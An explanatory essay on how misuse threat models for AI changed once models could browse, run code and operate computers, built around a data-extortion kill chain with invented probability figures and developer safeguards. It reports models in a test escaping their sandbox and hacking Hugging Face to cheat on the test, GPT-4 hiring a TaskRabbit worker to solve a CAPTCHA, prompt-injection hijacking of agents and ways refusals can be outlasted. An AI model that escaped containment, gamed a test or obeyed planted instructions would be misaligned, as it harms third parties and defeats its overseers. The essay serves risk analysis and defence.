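# How misuse threat models changed when AI systems could act as well as answer

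## What a misuse threat model contains, and the chatbot version of 2023

A misuse threat model is an explicit account of who could use an AI system to cause harm, by which steps, with what help from the system, and how severe the harm would be. AI developers write such accounts to decide what to test before they release a system and which protections to build around it. Governments do something similar when they decide which systems need oversight. The practice comes from computer security and national security, where analysts have long tried to work out in advance how an adversary would proceed. It entered AI companies' published policies in late 2023, when the developers Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first frameworks for managing extreme risks. By mid-2025 more than a dozen firms had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*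 (2025). (The Forum is an industry body; its members at that time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

Most early accounts described the misuse of a chatbot. A person typed a question, the system returned text, and the person did everything else. AI systems can now also browse the web, run code and operate a computer, which changes nearly every part of the threat model.

### The parts, in one example

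Take data extortion, a crime in which someone steals an organisation's files and demands money for not publishing them. A simple version has six steps:

1. Choose a target.
2. Get into its network.
3. Find the data that would hurt most if it became public.
4. Copy it out.
5. Set the demand.
6. Negotiate.

An *attack pathway* consists of the ordered steps that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm. Security specialists call it a kill chain.

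The *operator* is whoever directs the AI system towards the harmful goal. In data extortion, the operator might be one person with little technical training or an established gang. The analyst has to specify which, because a novice and a gang lack different things. The operator's *goal* determines where the pathway ends. A spy who wants the same files stops after step four and tries to leave no trace, while an extortionist has to announce the theft to get paid.

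*Uplift* is how much more the operator can achieve with the AI system than without it. It is measured against a *baseline* of what the operator already has, which might include a search engine, ready-made hacking software, money or experienced friends. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Every operator arrives with part of a ladder already built, and AI can add rungs. The same system can therefore matter a great deal to one operator and hardly at all to another, who may already have what it provides or may lack something no software can supply, such as fissile material.

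Because every step has to succeed, help matters most at the step where the operator is weakest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 5% chance of getting in and a 90% chance of managing each of the other five steps. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI system that raises the chance of getting in to 20% increases the total to about 12%. One that only makes the negotiation certain to succeed increases it to 3.3%. The weakest step is the *bottleneck*, and finding it is a large part of threat modeling.

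*Severity* is how bad the result would be. Developers reserve their strictest rules for catastrophes, and the Frontier Model Forum puts the economic threshold for a catastrophe at tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Extorting one company falls far short of that, but extorting thousands might reach it, so the number of attacks an operator can run matters as well as the quality of each.

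A *threshold* is the point at which a developer has promised to test a model further or protect it better. It is usually a level of ability, such as being able to take a novice through a break-in at a well-defended company. A *safeguard* is a protection against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, running software that flags suspicious requests, or checking who may have an account.

The help can come from a chatbot, which returns text, or from an agent. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools and reacting to the results. It needs *tool access*, the ability to act through software: search, a browser, a code terminal, a computer's screen and keyboard, or connected accounts. It also needs a *scaffold* (many developers say "harness"), the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and instructions, and lets it run for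 many steps. The same model can run behind a chat window or inside a scaffold, so an analyst who names only the model leaves out much of what determines the danger. In a June 2026 brief on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum treated the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools as separate layers, each with its own protective practices.

### How developers build threat scenarios now

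Threat modelling for AI now follows a recognisable method, at least by the industry's own account. Analysts can start from an outcome, such as a cyberattack that sets off a crisis in financial markets, and work back to what an AI system might contribute. Or they can start from something a model does well and ask how someone could misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum advises doing both. This produces a threat scenario, a concrete story that names the tasks involved, the model abilities an adversary would exploit and the other tools they would need. Some developers then tie the scenarios to outcomes they regard as intolerable and test how far a model would help someone bring them about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists this among the newer approaches.

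*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, February 2026) sets out the procedure for computer crime. Applied to data extortion, it would have roughly three steps. Analysts first lay out the kill chain, drawing on existing catalogues of attacker behaviour such as MITRE ATT&CK. They then write down their assumptions about which tools, skills and resources the attack requires, how capable the attacker is (from a novice to a well-resourced professional group) and which software weaknesses are in scope. Finally, they write the scenario, which includes the type of attacker, the weakness exploited, the techniques, the stages and an estimate of the damage.

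Analysts next look for bottlenecks, the stages where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage. The Forum suggests that developers explicitly match the threat model to the tests they run. If gaining access to a network is the bottleneck, the developer needs to know whether the model can break into a realistic one, and a good score on a network security quiz will not settle that. Analysts are then supposed to revise the whole threat model, including its assumptions, as incident reports and new test results arrive.

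All this is sensible, but it leaves a great deal to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have limited evidence about how harm would come about, and that their risk estimates are more often qualitative than numerical. Numerical estimates tend to come from expert opinion because there are few past cases to count. That is a good reason to insist on written assumptions, but threat models in 2023 left several important ones unstated.

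### The chatbot version

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a long safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The company had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, eventually more than 50, to probe early versions of the model, including one with minimal safety measures. Those who worked on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons explored whether GPT-4 could provide the necessary information to someone trying to develop, acquire or disperse one. That question contains much of the chatbot version of the threat model, in which a person intends harm and the model supplies information.

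OpenAI described information as one "ingredient" of a weapon. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules make hard to get, so GPT-4 alone was not enough. But it could speed up the research. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 got them to an answer sooner, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key source of risk was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. It expected this to help most those individuals and groups outside government who had no formal scientific training.

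This is weak evidence for a claim about novices. OpenAI did not report how many questions the testers asked or how much the time savings varied, and the people who saved time were specialists. OpenAI also said that the exercise did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for such a purpose. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could set an attacker back, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The answers were worst when testers asked for multi-step instructions.

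The findings on computer crime were milder still. They suggest that a person still had to work on each of the six steps of data extortion. GPT-4 struggled to list targets. To help an attacker get in, it could draft a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks the recipient into handing over a password or opening a malicious file) if someone supplied background on the victim. It could also explain a flaw in a short piece of code, but it did poorly at writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. It was no better than existing tools at finding a way around a network. It might speed up summarising stolen data. OpenAI's cybersecurity findings do not cover setting a demand or negotiating, though a model that drafts good emails would presumably have been some use in both.

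A similar worry reached US policy seven months later, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its leading example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

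A model trained to refuse still met the definition. Paul Scharre, annotating the order for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), gave as the reason that training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars, while undoing its refusals may cost a few hundred. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a later order, number 14409, contains similar tasks. The idea about non-experts outlasted the order. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found slight variations on that idea in the biological thresholds of most published frameworks.

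Some people in 2023 had already thought about models that act. The White House's two further examples of a dual-use model were one that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and one that evades human control through deception. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, place GPT-4 in a simple loop that allowed it to run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The Center wanted to know whether such a program, with a little money and a cloud server, could earn more money and set up more copies, and found that it could not.

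A chemistry tester got further by connecting GPT-4 to a literature search, a web search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a check on what suppliers sell, and used the combination to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI remarked that the same method could turn up alternatives to dangerous compounds. The tester then tried to buy one of the harmless chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home, for reasons OpenAI could not establish. By any current definition this was a small agent working on a step of an attack pathway, but OpenAI's section on weapons covered the possibility in one sentence.

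### What the chatbot version took for granted

That emphasis was reasonable for the systems of early 2023. Most people used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, which gave one reply to each query. The model made things up and could take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so it was weakest at the long, multi-step jobs that make up an attack. A person had to check each answer, discard the bad ones and act on the rest. The failed attempt at self-copying also supported this emphasis, though OpenAI cautioned that the Alignment Research Center never had the final model and could not give it extra training for the task.

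But the chatbot threat model depends on four mostly unstated assumptions: a person performs every step, skill is the main constraint, evaluators can judge a model's help one answer at a time, and harm requires a malicious user.

If people perform every step of an attack, their number and the hours they have limit how many attacks they can carry out. An extortionist who reads each victim's files and negotiates with each victim can handle only so many, however good the chatbot's advice. The Frontier Model Forum now draws this contrast, saying that the expertise and availability of human operators limit attacks in which AI only assists, while a fully autonomous system could work on many targets at once without a break. At the 3% chance of success in the invented figures above, ten attempts would probably all fail, but ten thousand would produce about 300 successes on average.

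Focusing on non-experts assumes that knowledge is what attackers lack. That is plausible up to a point for a biological weapon, although OpenAI's own remarks about equipment and materials indicate that knowledge is not the only constraint. The assumption seems weaker for data extortion, because an experienced gang already knows how to do all six steps and may instead lack the staff to sort a million stolen documents or bargain in a dozen languages. OpenAI's evidence was about the time skilled testers saved, yet the company read it mainly as a warning about unskilled people.

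OpenAI measured harm answer by answer. Its automated tests estimated how often a prompt aimed at a forbidden category, such as advice on illegal acts, produced forbidden text. Its defences also worked largely at this level. OpenAI trained the model to refuse bad requests and trained classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help the company spot violations. It acknowledged that this way of assessing harmful content left out the context of use. The White House likewise told the Department of Energy to build tools that evaluate a model's ability "to generate outputs" that may represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

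But few of the later steps in data extortion look forbidden on their own. Office workers copy folders, rank documents by sensitivity and write firm letters about payment every day, and the harm only shows when someone sees the steps together. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) similarly argues that monitoring for agents should differ from monitoring for chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code execution and data access, with nothing alarming in any single exchange.

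An AI system can cause the kind of harm a misuse threat model covers without a malicious user, although the word "misuse" implies one. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved from system to system and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The people who set the test did not intend the break-in. One can object that this was a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend) and belongs in a different document, which is fair as far as blame goes. But the intrusion included several of the steps an extortionist would need, and an analyst who began by asking who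 would want to attack Hugging Face would have missed it.

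## What browsing, code execution and computer use let a model do

Threat models for chatbots assumed that a person had to carry out whatever the model wrote. With a tool, software carries out one kind of action in place of the person.

A model uses tools in a loop. The scaffold adds a description of each available tool to the model's input, along with the user's request. The model writes a command in a fixed format, such as a search query. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the input, and the model writes its next command. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or someone stops it. In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* introduced an early version, in which companies such as Expedia and Instacart each supplied a list of actions that ChatGPT could call when a request needed them.

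OpenAI recognised the risk of misuse immediately. Its testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, and the company warned that tools could make fraudsters and abusers more capable. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had helped test GPT-4, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world with humans "out of the loop". The degree of human involvement depends on the tool.

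### Search and browsing

Given a question, a browsing model writes search queries, opens pages and uses what it reads to choose the next query. The 2023 browsing plugin could only make GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not fill in a form. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* reported that an OpenAI cofounder had once said POST requests, which submit data to a site, would require much more caution.

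Tools that only let a model read information are still useful to an attacker. The 2023 test in which GPT-4 looked for purchasable chemicals relied largely on lookup tools. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also warned that people seeking weapons might benefit from combining the model with browsing and open-source software.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) describes a system that searches, reads and changes direction over many steps, then writes a report with citations. In data extortion, such a system can take over most of step one, choosing a target, from a person. GPT-4 had struggled to list targets from memory, whereas a browsing agent can work through company websites and news reports. It could also do the research for step five by estimating what a victim can afford.

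OpenAI worried about individuals' privacy because deep research made it easier to assemble scattered facts about a person, which may reveal far more together than separately. The company therefore trained the model to refuse requests for private details such as home addresses, even when they are available online, and added a blocklist. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

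Deep research could not get past login pages, and testers found it reasoning as if it had tools it lacked. The content of a page could also mislead it. These faults matter less for choosing targets than for most tasks, because an extortionist with a list of ten names can still use the eight that are right if two are wrong.

### Code execution

With a code tool, a model can take a task and perhaps some files, write a program, run it, and work from the output or error message. A chatbot user in 2023 had to copy the code out, run it and paste the error back in. The model can now do this without the user, which matters because most programs fail the first time.

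How much code execution helps an attacker depends on whether the model has a network connection. OpenAI ran its 2023 code interpreter in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) without internet access, and kept that arrangement for deep research. In such a sandbox, the model can take over only step three, by writing a program to sort stolen files that the operator uploads. With a connection, the model can also attempt step two, getting in, and step four, copying the data out.

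OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a test of almost exactly those steps. The company built a simulated network resembling a small online retailer's and gave each model standard hacking tools, a key to the first machine and the goal of extracting sensitive data from cloud storage. To do this, the model had to move between systems and exploit mistakes in their set-up. In 30 trials per configuration, none of the three models tested succeeded unaided or with a rough plan. Without help, they usually found two of the servers and got stuck. All three had a high success rate when given part of the solution as code.

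That result aged quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face came a year later.

### Screen and keyboard control

Most software has buttons rather than a list of actions that a model can call. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described how a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate such software. The model receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels the cursor must move, and returns a click or text to type. The scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to others.

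Screen control lets a model do the parts of the extortionist's job that happen on websites built for people. It could open the accounts an attack needs, or enter a stolen password on an ordinary login page at step two. At step six, a chatbot can draft a reply to a victim, but a person has to paste it into the message window and watch for an answer. A model with screen control can send the reply and watch for the answer itself.

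Anthropic argued that computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has, so the concern was present-day harm rather than catastrophe. It kept the model at its existing safety level. It also argued, rightly it seems, that it was better to address the problems early than to add the feature later to a far more dangerous model.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because when an operator lacks labour rather than knowledge, letting a model use a computer can matter more than improving its skills. Anthropic conceded that computer use might worsen the risks of later models. It judged that the feature could not yet work at a scale that raised the danger, but it still monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media or registering web domains.

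The 2024 version was clumsy. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The next-best system of its kind scored 7.7%, and people score 70–75%. It missed notifications that appeared between screenshots, and during one demonstration it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone.

The choice of tool can make a model worse at one step of a task and better at the next. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) reports tests of Operator, a browser-using agent built on the model GPT-4o. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed prompts, while ordinary GPT-4o managed 86%. Operator tended to read long random strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it got characters wrong. Yet it could sign up with a cloud provider and start a rented server 60% of the time, or 80% with better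 prompts.

### Connected accounts and memory

A connector links an agent to an account such as Gmail or GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), connectors at launch let the agent read and summarise, but the agent could act on a site only after the user logged in through its browser. An extortionist with access to a stolen mailbox could use a connector at step three to search years of correspondence for the most damaging material, and the logged-in browser at step six.

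Memory matters when a job lasts longer than one session. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), distinguishes short-term memory, the text currently in the model's input, from long-term memory, which the agent stores outside the model and looks up when needed.

 

An extortionist bargaining with forty victims needs a record of what each has offered, and a model with long-term memory can keep one. But false entries in a model's memory also persist, so an attacker can plant one and wait for the model to act on it.

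OpenAI switched memory off when it launched ChatGPT agent so that nobody could trick the agent into leaking it. The company said it might revisit the decision, and apparently it did. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue, lists chat history and stored memories among what the product can access.

### Several agents under one coordinator

A coordinator is an agent whose tools include other agents. It divides the overall goal into assignments, hands each to a worker with its own tools, and decides what to do with the results. In data extortion, a coordinator lets a model take over management, such as deciding which victim needs attention and who deals with it, but none of the six steps that a model could not already take over. Management is the work that limits how many attacks a small gang can run at once.

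A model that coordinates work can also pass tasks back to people. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, one exercise had the model message a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The worker asked whether the sender was a robot.

Errors are the main difficulty, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. Suppose a job needs twenty actions in a row and agents get each one right 95% of the time. Without any checking, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time. A coordinator that tests each result and repeats the bad ones can do much better. Zhang and colleagues add threats specific to groups, including collusion between agents and harmful instructions that spread from one to another, but they classify these dangers and give little idea how common they are.

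### ChatGPT agent and its controls

In July 2025 OpenAI put most of these tools into one product. ChatGPT agent had a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and connectors, all on a virtual computer that kept its state as the model switched between them. The agent could download a file, process it in the terminal and inspect the result in the browser. OpenAI said that the added tools and wider audience made its overall risk profile higher. (It also applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.)

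The product had four main controls:

- **Confirmations.** The agent asks the user before an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites, such as email and banking, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.
- **Terminal limits.** Commands can fetch images and certain datasets from the internet but cannot send data out freely.
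- **Refusals.** OpenAI trained the model to turn down some tasks altogether, including transfers between financial accounts.

OpenAI compared the model with two versions of Operator, the original and a May 2025 replacement built on its o3 model.

| Share of test cases handled correctly | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
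| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignores irrelevant planted instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protects data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protects data it would have to go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

Small gaps in this table probably mean little. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2025) had reported a 94% confirmation rate for the o3 Operator, and it said the 91% for ChatGPT agent was an underestimate. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

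The fall from 98% to 89% on financial transfers is harder to dismiss, because a refusal rate that sounds high can be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a thief has a victim's bank password and tries six differently worded requests. If each has an independent 2% chance of getting past the model, at least one succeeds about 11% of the time. If each has an 11% chance, at least one succeeds about 50% of the time. These are not estimates of successful theft, since real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some websites.

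Confirmations are meant to catch mistakes and do little to stop a malicious user, who will simply click yes. In a trial of 100 typical tasks, Operator without safeguards made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%. Watch mode takes up a malicious user's time because someone has to stay and watch. Usage limits, which OpenAI listed in May as a defence against abuse at scale, also slow such a user down. Most paying customers got 40 ChatGPT agent messages a month, which would hinder an attempt to extort a thousand companies.

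### Coding agents and free frameworks

By late 2026 coding agents could work for hours on a single assignment, editing files, running tests and trying again when something failed. This matters for misuse because attacks also involve long sequences of steps, and an agent that recovers from its own errors needs a person's help at fewer of them. Coding and computer-use tools have also continued to merge. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* reports that Anthropic gave its coding agent control of the screen, blocked investment and trading apps by default, and trained the agent not to move money. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards were not absolute.

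Operators can, however, use a free scaffold instead of a company's product. Such scaffolds have existed since Auto-GPT appeared in the spring of 2023, and they can be connected to a commercial model or to one downloaded and run privately. The operator then loses the product's confirmations, watch mode and terminal limits unless they rebuild them. A commercial model still has its developer's refusals and monitoring. A downloaded model has only the refusals, which people can cheaply remove with further training.

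Websites also have more difficulty recognising an agent that a criminal has built. ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs every web request, according to the AI Agent Index, so websites can identify it. A criminal has no reason to add such a signature to a home-made agent. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) treats purpose-built malicious agents as a separate security problem, and proposes work on detecting them, scoring agents' reputations and sharing threat intelligence. Criminals have already used agent frameworks in attacks, which a later section examines.

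### Misuse and hijacking

Tools also expose innocent users to attack. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, website or other material that a user's agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them and, for instance, send out the user's private data. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

Researchers at the security firm Radware demonstrated that an attacker could exploit the connection between ChatGPT's Deep Research agent and a user's mailbox by sending that user an email (The Record, *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

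In data extortion, an attacker can work through the victim's own AI agent, which may search the files and copy them out. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the agent already has access, and doesn't need an AI system of their own. An analyst who asked how much uplift AI gave the attacker over a search engine would find none and miss the danger.

The risk from hijacking depends on how much the agent can reach and how easily planted text can redirect it. A mediocre agent with access to a company's mail is therefore a more serious exposure than a brilliant one with no accounts. Developers have made agents harder to redirect. Operator followed 23% of 31 test injections, down from 62% without protections, and a separate monitor caught the one case that OpenAI still considered truly concerning. But ChatGPT agent on its own failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make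 it fetch and disclose sensitive data.

OpenAI's Operator system card usefully separates cases by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". A case is misuse if the user is malicious and hijacking if the website is. The break-in at Hugging Face falls in the misaligned-model category, because nobody had asked for it.

Some safeguards can protect a user whose agent is hijacked but do little to stop a user who is malicious. Asking the user to confirm an agent's actions gives a hijacking victim the chance to notice that something is wrong, but it barely slows a criminal. A request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions another common measure, least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. That limits what a hijacker can steal, but a malicious operator will give his own agent whatever access the attack needs.

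## Information uplift and execution uplift

Once a model can act through tools, analysts have to count two kinds of uplift. *Information uplift* comes from advice, explanations or plans that a person then acts on, while *execution uplift* comes from steps the AI system carries out itself. A chatbot that explains a flaw in a company's login page gives information uplift, because someone still has to attack the page. An agent that finds the flaw, gets in and copies the files gives execution uplift, even if its operator never learns what the flaw was.

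Anthropic (2025) made much the same distinction when it warned that criminals were using models to perform sophisticated cyberattacks as well as to get advice about them. Zhang and colleagues contrast agents that only write malicious text with agents that carry out every step from gathering information to delivering the attack.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Either kind of uplift can come from information or from execution. The specialists who tested GPT-4 in 2023 saved hours by using information from the model, which is a gain in throughput. A novice whose agent breaks into a network gains a capability through execution.

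### Mixed cases

Suppose a chatbot writes an extortionist a program that ranks stolen files by how damaging their release would be. The extortionist still has to run the program, notice when it crashes and judge whether the output makes sense. This is nearly execution uplift if the program works the first time, but closer to information uplift if the extortionist has to spend an evening fixing it.

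A person and a model can also share the planning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes people who gave an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen password, and left it to look around, write scripts and keep trying. The operators supplied the overall plan, but most of the decisions that made it work came from the model.

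Troubleshooting during the act is harder to classify. Someone halfway through a computer break-in can paste in an error message and get a correction within seconds. The model has only given advice, but the advice came when the step would otherwise have failed, so it is more like help from an accomplice on the phone than information from a manual read beforehand.

As a rough test, the help an AI gave with a step was execution if the step would finish after the operator walked away, and information if it would stop. The answer can differ between steps of one attack, so it is better to label steps than whole attacks or AI systems. The operations Anthropic describes range from conversations about writing malware, through agents that ran commands while a person made every targeting decision, to groups of agents that worked on several victims for hours or days with little supervision.

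### The chain model

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Let p₁ be the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds once the first has, and so on. For the six steps of data extortion, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The chance that an attempt fails is 1 − P. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − P)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

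Some steps can succeed by more than one route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats getting into a network as a step that fails only if both phishing and an attack on a software flaw fail. If each has a 30% chance of success and the two are independent, the step has a 51% chance of success. An agent with time to try both routes can therefore make the step more likely to succeed without being especially good at either.

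Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = operators × attempts per operator × P × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built from these four factors. It calls an increase in P "efficacy uplift" and an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift". "Target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims, which mainly raises the harm per successful attack.

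The following figures are invented. An extortionist working alone has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the six steps. Advice from a chatbot raises that chance to 70% at every step. Alternatively, an agent takes over the first four steps (choosing a target, getting in, finding the data and copying it out) and succeeds at each 90% of the time. The extortionist still sets the demand and negotiates, with a 50% chance of succeeding at each.

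| Invented example | One attempt | At least one success in two | At least one success in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.6% | 3% | 27% |
| With advice | 11.8% | 22% | 92% |
| With an agent for four steps | 16.4% | 30% | 97% |

On a single attempt, the agent is only slightly better than the advice, but its larger effect is to allow more attempts. Someone following advice has to do all six steps by hand and might manage two attempts in a few months, for a 22% chance of at least one success. With the agent, the same person might manage twenty in that time, for a 97% chance. The average number of successes rises fourteenfold, from about 0.24 to 3.3. If each victim suffers the same damage, expected harm rises by the same factor, even if no one new takes up extortion.

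An operator can also have both kinds of help. If the agent does its four steps and also coaches the extortionist on the last two, raising the chance of success on each from 50% to 70%, a single attempt succeeds about 32% of the time.

### Where the arithmetic breaks

The 97% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that every target uses the same security product, and there is a 20% chance that the agent can get past it, in which case 82% of attempts succeed. The average attempt still succeeds 16.4% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts falls to 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the product stops them all.

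The average number of successes is still 3.3, because the fifth of cases that go well produce a great many. Shared causes of failure therefore matter a lot to a spy who needs to succeed once, but less to an analyst estimating the total harm from extortion.

AI agents repeat their failures. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of ordinary banking work, agents tried each of 25 tasks eight times. One model passed at least 44% of its attempts overall. If the tasks had been equally hard, it should have left fewer than one unsolved on average, but it left five. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the mathematics for problems of unequal difficulty. Repeated attempts quickly solve the easy ones and leave the hard ones, so under fairly mild assumptions the overall failure rate declines much more slowly than the simple formula implies.

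Correlation between steps can make an attack more likely to succeed than the steps' average success rates suggest. Suppose an attack has six steps, each of which works 90% of the time against the half of companies that are badly defended and 10% of the time against the rest. A tester who measured each step separately would find an average success rate of 50% and multiply the six rates to get 1.6%. The true figure is about 27%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a badly defended company. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Anterola and colleagues define theirs that way, but acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

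Defenders also learn from repeated attacks. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the kill chain to computer intrusions, drawing on attacks that Lockheed Martin's response team observed. They argued that repetition is a liability for the attacker, because a defender has to break only one step and every failed attempt leaves traces that help to block the next. Suppose each failure cuts the agent's chance of success by a fifth, from 16.4% to 13.1%, then to 10.5%. The chance of at least one success is then 57% over twenty attempts and only 58% over an unlimited number.

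This is reassuring only if the same defender sees the attempts or defenders share what they find. Nobody may learn anything from twenty attempts spread across twenty small firms. The argument also assumes that attackers reuse their tools, which Hutchins and colleagues thought they had to do to make intrusions economical. Anthropic reports that one Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. If rebuilding takes little effort, much of what defenders learned from the last attempt no longer helps them.

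If any step in the chain is impossible, P is zero and more attempts don't help. But testers should be slow to conclude that a step is impossible. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of trials without a success does not prove that the true chance is zero. An agent with a 5% chance of success per trial would fail thirty independent trials in a row about a fifth of the time. Given twenty more independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

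A more common obstacle is a step that a person can do, but only slowly. In the example, about 13 of the agent's 20 attempts reach the point where the extortionist has to set a demand. If the extortionist has time for only two of these, the average number of successes drops from 3.3 to 0.5.

### From skill to money, access and intent

Someone who relies on advice needs the skill to use it and the time to carry out every step. An agent reduces the need for both. The remaining obstacle is then more likely to be a lack of money, access or desire to do harm.

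Every attempt costs money because it uses computing time. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $200. With 16.4% of attempts succeeding, each success costs about $1,200 on average. An operator who expects $5,000 from a typical victim would keep going, while one who expects $500 would stop.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in computer crime is that it makes slow, expensive or technically demanding stages of an attack much faster, cheaper and easier. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Obscure software has been safe partly because attacking it was unprofitable. If a little-used program has 1,000 users,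 each worth $20 to a thief, searching for a flaw would lose money at a cost of $40,000 but could be profitable at $5,000.

The same paper explains why unreliable models can still be useful to criminals. If a model reports a flaw that isn't there in 10% of attempts, the criminal loses roughly 10% of the value. An extortionist with plenty of other targets can accept that failure rate, though a hospital or an airline could not. The argument applies only when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, so it does not hold for a spy who has one chance to enter a closely watched network.

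Access includes an account with a capable model. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. The key's owner is charged for the thief's computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Access also includes things the agent cannot make for itself, such as laboratory materials or a way into a closed network.

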